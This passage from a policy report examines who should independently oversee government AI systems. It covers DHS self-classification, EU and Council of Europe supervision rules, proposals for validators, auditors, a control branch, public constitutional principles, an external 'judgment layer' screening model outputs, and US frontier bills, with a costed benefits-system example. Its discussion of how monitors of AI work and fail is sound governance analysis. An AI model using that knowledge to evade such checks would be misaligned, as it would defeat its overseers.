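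*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes a similar argument about border surveillance towers. The towers' software picks out what is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS classed the towers as not high-impact because they "merely" give alerts. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. She is persuasive about the towers, but her broader claim that DHS has declined to class its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact goes too far, since the department gave that label to Mobile Fortify, its facial recognition app. In January, the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was already using the app but had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

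Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the revised inventory DHS published in July with the January version. The border agency had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the exemption might apply. It had also deleted that tool's safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress".

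Other changes went the opposite way. The airport security agency raised one screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated from one to five how likely an immigrant was to abscond. A department that classifies its own systems will sometimes be strict with itself, but if it doesn't give its reasons, an outsider can't tell whether a downgrade was careful or merely convenient.

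*What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS adopted a new AI policy in October that lets its Chief AI Officer waive any of the policy's requirements, even the bans on certain uses. The department's leaders could have repealed the bans anyway, since the policy is its own, but a waiver from one official is probably quicker and less conspicuous.

Agencies were already classifying their own AI systems before the current administration. Just Security reported that, under the earlier rules, DHS decided a border surveillance tool did not affect people's rights because an agent reviewed its output. But OMB, an office outside the department, had a larger part in the process then than it does now. DHS (2024) said that 24 of its 29 deployed uses affecting rights or safety met the required safeguards, and that OMB had approved short extensions for the other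 five. OMB answers to the president, as DHS does, so it was independent of the department but not of the government.

Letting agencies classify their own systems makes practical sense because their staff know what the systems do. OMB would need about 22 people for a year to spend ten hours on each of the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory. But the conflict of interest is sharpest for the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then exempted. Spending 40 hours on each of those would take fewer than three people for a year, which seems a small staff for systems of this kind.

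### Supervision of public bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on self-assessment. Its high-risk systems include many that public bodies use to assess benefit claims, examine asylum applications or estimate whether someone will commit a crime. For most of these, the developer checks its own system against the Act's requirements before launch, with no outside assessor. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessment. A benefits agency that builds its own risk score is both developer and operator, so it certifies its own system.

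A developer may also conclude that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption resembles the American "principal basis" test, except that a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. A developer therefore could not have exempted something like the Hurricane Score by arguing that an official makes the final decision.

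The Act is stricter about who supervises police, migration, border and court systems once they are in use. Article 74 requires each country to choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Those conditions, set by the EU's 2016 directive on police data, include a separate budget, control over the authority's own staff, and dismissal of its members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the job. The authority can examine documentation and training data, obtain source code when other ways of testing are not enough, and order a system out of use. On paper, it does better on the six tests than any of the American overseers in the table, though its expertise will depend on the funding the country provides.

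That special rule doesn't cover benefit systems. Their supervisory authority must act independently and impartially, but the Act doesn't expressly stop a minister from dismissing its head. The overseer of a system like the Dutch childcare model could therefore have less protection from dismissal than the overseer of a police database. But police and migration systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register, so people must rely on the authority to check them. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

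Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. A fine is a weak threat to a ministry because the money only moves from one public account to another, as it did when the Dutch tax authority was fined. A fine may still embarrass the minister or strain the ministry's budget, but an order to stop using the system is likely to have more effect.

The European Commission's proposed delay to December 2027 would cover both these high-risk duties and the human oversight required by Article 14. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives public bodies until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already on the market into compliance, and some of those systems will be out of service by then.

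The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Under Article 26, each country that joins must have an oversight body that works "independently and impartially" and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. That wording covers money and skill, and loosely covers the power to act, but it doesn't say who may appoint or remove the overseers. A government could argue that an official whom it can dismiss at will still works independently. The treaty exempts national security activities and leaves out national defence. Countries report on their own compliance to a conference of the countries that have joined, so they partly oversee themselves.

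### Political control or insulation

Roberts bases his case for presidential control of overseers on accountability to voters. When officials use power badly, he writes in *Slaughter*, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a protected inspector blocked a rise in rent allowances because the software made too many mistakes, tenants would have nobody to vote out. A protected overseer can also be wrong for a long time, as the Dutch Council of State was about childcare benefits.

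Roberts adds that insulating an agency from the president doesn't free it from politics. He quotes an earlier article by Elena Kagan, a justice who dissented in *Slaughter*, which said that insulation tends to increase Congress's influence instead. An AI overseer whose budget depends on a legislative committee might go easy on a system that brings jobs to the chair's district.

He makes much of the case for insulation himself in *Cook*. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and then created a bank to put the power to print money out of its own reach. Alexander Hamilton wanted the later national bank to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". A housing minister who has promised savings before an election is similarly tempted to launch a risk score that nobody has tested properly.

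It also matters whether an overseer looks independent. Roberts thought that the central bank needed to look independent, and that governors who feared dismissal would think about it when they spoke and voted. If the minister can dismiss the inspector, tenants have less reason to believe a report that clears the score, even if the report is accurate. A minister whose system is sound can therefore benefit from having an inspector nobody can dismiss.

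Vermeule's objections to moving decisions to outsiders, such as expense and lost expertise, apply more strongly to the power to stop a system than to the power to report on it. The accountability argument does too. Stopping a system means deciding whether its benefits are worth its errors, which is the kind of choice voters expect elected leaders to make. Reporting the error rate leaves that choice to the leaders and helps voters judge it. Dismissing an inspector for publishing an accurate error rate would make the president less accountable, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts's own reasoning.

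A protected inspector could still abuse the power to publish, perhaps by examining only the programmes of a party they dislike or by releasing a damaging report the week before an election. Choosing some systems at random and fixing publication dates in advance would make both abuses harder.

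## Proposals for independent control of government models

All safeguards for an inspector depend on some institution employing one. Reformers have suggested giving the job to a separate team within the agency, private audit firms, a new branch of government, or software that screens a model's outputs. At least in the United States, the proposals that would give the overseer the most power over a system tend to be the least compatible with existing law.

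### Validators inside the agency

The simplest change leaves the agency in charge but stops the staff who build or buy a model from approving it. Banks have experience with this separation because a faulty model can cost them billions. In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Such guidance isn't binding law, and regulators can revise it, but a benefits agency could easily adopt the idea.

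Under the 2011 guidance, validators were to examine the theory and data behind a model, compare its predictions with later results and keep watching it after launch. Developers could run some of the tests themselves if an independent person reviewed the work critically. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the launch, and no influence if the developers can ignore them.

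A separate team can still miss a simple mistake. In January 2012 JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of a trading portfolio. According to the bank's own report, a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the correct result is 2 divided by 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 2 divided by 10, or 20%. This made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost about $6 billion on it that year, though the spreadsheet was one of several causes.

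In a benefits agency, the agency head would appoint and pay the validators and could transfer them. The validators would have better access to the data than any outsider, and they might well ask why the Housing Support Agency's data team counted repayments as proof of debt. But they could stop a launch only if the head backed them. A bank's validators have some extra support because outside supervisors can examine their work and penalise the bank. Few benefits agencies have a comparable supervisor for their models, so an agency that copied the bank's team would usually lack that outside support.

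### Outside auditors and who pays them

A private auditor doesn't work for the agency head, but may depend on the agency for next year's contract. The same problem arises when AI companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which Politico obtained in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let AI companies pay them, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

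A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when they are independent of the firms they audit. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The result also may not carry over to government models, because measuring pollution is easier than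 deciding whether a model treats tenants fairly.

A government could copy the central pool, but it would then be paying its own auditors. The legislature should therefore control the money, and the assignments should be random. Licensing creates a similar problem, because an auditor whose licence a minister can revoke at will has little more security than an employee.

In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asks for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models and for the government, rather than AI companies, to set the safety standards. This arrangement is sensible when a company is being audited, but when the government operates the model, it would let the government set the standards for its own work.

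### A separate supervisory branch

Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, wanted a government with five branches instead of three. One of the added branches would have a "control" power to impeach and censure officials, audit them and order corrective measures. He worried that a legislature with these powers would overuse them against a president from another party, or never use them at all. Taiwan adopted part of his plan and has a Control Yuan, or control branch.

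Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* proposes a separate body that could halt a government AI system, restrict where officials use it or alter its development within fixed limits. Because a new constitutional branch is unrealistic for most countries, he suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause, perhaps with seats for the groups its decisions affect. He would also require specific legislation before a public body uses predictive technology, so that it could not buy a risk-scoring tool as routinely as word-processing software. Citizens would then at least know that each system exists. He allows some secrecy about how a surveillance system is used on particular people, but sees no democratic justification for hiding a whole system.

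This proposal does better than the others on appointment, removal and power, but politicians can leave the posts empty. In Taiwan, the president nominates the Control Yuan's members and the legislature must consent. Between 2005 and 2008, a legislature led by the president's opponents left the body without members for more than three years. Letting members stay until their successors take office would reduce this risk.

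The power to alter a system's development is useful, but it can also compromise an overseer's independence. An overseer that tells the Housing Support Agency to drop an indicator is helping to design the system, and will be judging its own advice when a tenant complains. It would be safer for the overseer to require a result, such as fewer than 10% false flags, and let the agency work out how to achieve it.

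In the US federal government, the full version is probably impossible without a constitutional amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not itself appoint officials who carry out the law, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss most leaders of agencies that do. A version that only investigated and reported to Congress would have a better chance, but it would resemble the GAO more than Sun's control power.

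### Technical staff for legislatures and courts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice and stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. The Office of Technology Assessment was independent of the president but depended entirely on the legislators it advised. Experts can also gain too much influence over people who can't check what they say. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recommends letting public bodies hear from competing experts and question them much as lawyers cross-examine witnesses.

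Courts have stronger powers than a legislature's advisers, since a judge can order an agency to stop using a system. But they must wait for somebody to sue, and few judges can read a test report critically. American federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. A tribunal that hears many appeals about one system could employ a technical officer instead. If the officer spends 200 hours on the model at $60 an hour and 100 tenants appeal, the work costs $120 per appeal, compared with $20,000 for each tenant to hire an expert. The tribunal should give both sides the officer's findings so that they can challenge any mistake before it decides all 100 appeals.

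### Writing a model's principles in public

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow written principles, partly by having a model criticise answers that break them. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that a private company chose the principles. He proposes that the public write them. He also proposes that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model used in a country on these public principles, whether a government or a company runs the model.

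The drafting would follow a four-stage model that scholars recommend for ordinary constitutions. The government would first teach people about AI, then collect their proposals through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts and representatives would write the text in private so that they could bargain freely. Finally, the public or an elected body would debate the draft and vote on it. Scholars call this process hourglass-shaped because many people take part at the beginning and end but few in the middle.

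An "AI Court" would then hear complaints that a system had violated the principles. For example, if the constitution required fairness, the court might find that a lending model had wrongly refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Developers would use that case to train later models. Independent auditors would test whether models complied, and the law could protect compliant developers from lawsuits or fine noncompliant ones.

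Abiri calls this a thought experiment and assumes that the training method works as its developers claim. He concedes that individual decisions would remain hard to explain. The court's rulings would mainly influence new models, so a tenant who proved that the current model had misjudged her would still need an ordinary tribunal to restore her allowance. Because he doesn't offer a complete institutional design, it is hard to tell who would appoint, remove and pay the judges and auditors.

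The idea seems more practical on a smaller scale. The Housing Support Agency could ask tenants, landlords and caseworkers to help write the instructions its model follows, including what counts as "weak" evidence of income. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests similar assemblies for particular sectors, such as care for the elderly. An auditor could then test the model against a published rule that tenants had debated. Abiri warns that forcing private companies to train models on official principles might violate their freedom of speech. This approach would avoid that problem, because a government has much more freedom to control its own software's output. Participation doesn't guarantee fairness, however, since a majority of tenants might approve a rule that hurts the few with irregular wages.

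### A judge outside the model

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) starts from the rule against judging one's own case and reaches a much stronger conclusion than the courts did. He argues that when a model or its provider governs the model, that isn't governance at all, just as a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing.

Premise 1: Governing means judging whether another party has kept to a standard.

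Premise 2: A model that evaluates itself will tend to go wrong in its evaluation whenever it goes wrong in its work.

Premise 3: Even if the evaluation were flawless, nobody outside could verify that it was.

Conclusion: The function that judges a model must be structurally separate from the model and its provider.

Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer" between the model and its users. Every request and answer would pass through the layer, which could intervene before an answer took effect. Someone other than the system's operator would produce and run the layer, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. The layer would be responsible for catching unlawful orders, which law-following AI relies on the model itself to refuse.

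Premise 2 is a good reason not to let a model review its own refusals. Premise 1 is too strong if it means self-judging is impossible. Tennis players can call their own lines, though less reliably, so the question is how much reliability a separate judge adds. Premise 3 is true of a closed system, but an outsider can verify some self-assessments by repeating them on a sample of cases.

The layer also has access to less information than the argument seems to require. Sawaf criticises regulators for judging outputs without reaching the processes that produce them, but the layer has a similar limitation because it sits between the user and the model. If it had the tenant's file, it could block a letter that mentions wages not recorded there. It would have more trouble detecting that the model treats people with foreign surnames harshly, because each refusal might look reasonable by itself. The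 layer would probably need its own model to work fast enough, and if both models came from the same supplier, they might misread cases in the same way.

Sawaf would have "the sovereigns", meaning governments acting for their citizens, write the layer's rules. That would make the rule-writer independent of a private provider, but not of a government that uses the model itself. In that case, a legislature or an independent overseer would need to write the rules. Sawaf replies to critics that outside control can have deep access if engineers design for it, but he leaves the technical details to another paper and offers no test of whether the layer works.

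### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate advanced AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
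|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
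| Other features | Least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He later introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18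 months to take effect.

All three bills are aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models. Neither the sponsors' statements nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions any duty on an agency that uses a model to decide claims. The bills would not have covered Horizon, Robodebt or MiDAS, because none was a frontier model. A benefits agency might gain indirectly by buying a tested model, but an evaluator checking whether a model would help with biological weapons is unlikely to discover that it misreads tenancy agreements.

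The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her as saying that "No industry gets to police itself". The same reasoning applies to a government. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary and also directs the Department of War and every other federal agency that buys models. A secretary might therefore approve a flawed model that the military wanted, or delay a sound one because its supplier had refused the military's terms. The second possibility is hard to dismiss after the Anthropic dispute, in which one federal court found that the government had retaliated against a supplier.

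The SAFE AI Act is probably the strictest of the three proposals with companies and the weakest at separating the regulator from a government customer. Its evaluators would have excellent access, but they would work for the same executive as that customer. Under the other two proposals, outside organisations would produce the evidence, so a secretary who ignored it would have to contradict them. That protection depends on whether the secretary can choose those organisations or remove their approval.

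*Slaughter* makes it difficult for Congress to create an independent commission, but Congress could improve any of the bills without one. It could require evaluators to send their findings to Congress and Commerce on the same day, and apply the evaluations to model versions built specially for the government. Neither change would help a tenant with a benefits claim. That would require a separate law, which a state could pass now for its own agencies because the bills leave stronger state laws in place.

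### One benefits system from purchase to appeal

Suppose the Housing Support Agency wants to replace its risk score with a language model that reads tenants' files and recommends which allowances to stop. It expects to act on 4,000 recommendations a year. The legislature has authorised the system, required all penalties to go to the treasury, and created an inspector with a fixed term and a separate budget.

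| Stage | Who decides | Who can correct the decision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Agency, under a contract that gives the inspector access and fixes the model version | Legislature's auditors | 80 |
| Testing | Inspector, who chooses the cases | Agency and supplier, by publishing a reply | 1,600 |
| Approval | Agency head, after 30 days of public comment on the test | Courts | 120 |
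| Changes | Agency, after repeating the inspector's test | Inspector, who can require new comments if over 1% of results differ | 200 a year |
| Logs | A public archive outside the agency's control | Legislature's auditors | 200 a year |
| Monitoring | Inspector, using 500 random decisions | Agency, by appealing to the tribunal | 1,000 a year |
| Suspension | Inspector, for up to 30 days | Tribunal, which must approve anything longer | 100 a year |
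| First review | An official who reads the file before seeing any model output | Tribunal | 1,000 a year |
| Appeal | Tribunal, with its own technical officer | Higher courts | 500 a year |

For the initial test, the inspector's staff read 600 past files without seeing the model's recommendations, which is enough to estimate the model's error rate to within about four percentage points. Each file takes two hours, and statisticians spend another 400 hours on the results, so five people can finish in eight weeks. Adding two weeks for the contract terms and 30 days for comments delays the launch by about 14 weeks.

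The agency head decides whether to launch the model so that the inspector never has an approval to defend. The limit on suspensions stops the inspector from ending a policy that the legislature chose. The agency should be able to correct urgent mistakes in the model immediately and repeat the test within ten days, rather than leave a known error in place.

Suspending a model is useful only if people can still do the work without it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that after Kentucky withdrew a faulty fraud detection system, the skills its social workers had lost did not return. The officials who review files without the model would stay in practice enough to take over for a month.

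Setting up the arrangement takes 1,800 hours and running it takes 3,000 hours a year, which is roughly three full-time staff in the first year and just under two afterwards. At $60 an hour, the first year costs $288,000 and each later year $180,000. But half of the yearly work is reviews and appeals that a fair agency would need anyway, so the division of roles itself costs about $108,000 to set up and $90,000 a year to run.

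Delay may cost more than staffing. If the new model would recover $1.5 million a year in genuine overpayments that the old score misses, waiting 14 weeks costs about $400,000 and brings the total cost of dividing control to about $870,000 over four years.

Suppose the model is as bad as the agency's first score, and each year 2,000 households pay an average of $1,000 that they don't owe. If nobody noticed for four years, tenants would lose $8 million. If the inspector's test would catch the problem, the arrangement is worth its cost when the chance of such a failure is more than about one in nine. This calculation gives a dollar wrongly taken from a tenant the same weight as a dollar the treasury fails to recover. Most people would probably give the tenant's dollar more weight, which would justify the arrangement at lower risks too.

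### Who checks the checker

The arrangement relies heavily on the inspector, who might be lazy, biased or hoping for a job with the supplier. Appointing someone to check the inspector raises the same worry about that person, and so on without end.

This regress adds little expense if each body rechecks only a random sample of the previous body's work. Suppose the inspector examines 20 systems a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $2 million. A second body that repeats a random tenth of the examinations adds $200,000, and a third that repeats a tenth of those adds $20,000 a year on average. An endless chain would add only about 11% to the inspector's $2 million. Random rechecks can also deter dishonest reports. If an auditor would gain $20,000 by going easy on a system, but has a one-in-ten chance of being caught by a recheck and losing a licence worth $300,000, her expected loss is $30,000,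 which is more than she would gain.

But someone must be willing to revoke the licence. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the prize lecture of Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for his work on designing institutions, addresses this problem. An institution's designers imagine a game in which everyone makes only legal moves, but in practice people can cheat, and so can the officials who are supposed to punish cheating. Hurwicz argued that the chain of guardians can end at a level where someone will enforce the rules because of their own ethical standards.

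Simon Clarke, an outside barrister who advised the Post Office, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, both had the conscience to put unwelcome advice in writing, but neither could force the body they advised to act on it. A final guardian therefore needs both a conscience and enough power to act on it. Whoever appoints the guardian can't be sure of that conscience in advance, and nobody would be left to correct a bad choice.

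The alternative is to have several bodies check one another. In the housing example, the inspector tests the agency's model, the agency can challenge the inspector before the tribunal, and the legislature's auditors can examine the logs. Tenants and their lawyers can use the published results against any of them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a much broader version, with checks between the people, the state, businesses and advanced AI systems, though it relies on the institutions of liberal democracies.

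Mutual checking depends on a person of conscience, who can be in any of the bodies involved. Suppose a single final guardian has a 90% chance of being someone who would expose a hidden fault, while each of four bodies has only a 60% chance of containing such a person. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is about 97%. If the same party appoints all four, they may stay silent together, and the chance could fall close to 60%. Bodies that deal with each other every year may also learn to trade favours. Each case still needs a final decision, so the tribunal decides how long a suspension lasts, but it doesn't need final authority over other matters.

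Scarce expertise makes capture more likely. Giving a 1,600-hour test to each of the 445 high-impact uses in the American federal inventory would take about 430 people a full year. A two-year ban on moving between the inspector's office and a supplier would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also shrink the pool of recruits. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be recruited from the same pool. Evaluators who worked beside a company's engineers every day might also become reluctant to embarrass them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would help, but they would know less about each model.

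Several checkers can also be worse than one if each relies on the others. If one careful checker catches 80% of serious faults, three equally careful and independent checkers would catch about 99%. But if each of the three relaxes because two others are looking, and catches only 40%, together they catch about 78%, at three times the cost of one checker. When a fault gets through, each can blame the others. A law that divides control should name the official responsible for each stage and require the government to publish how many faults that official missed.
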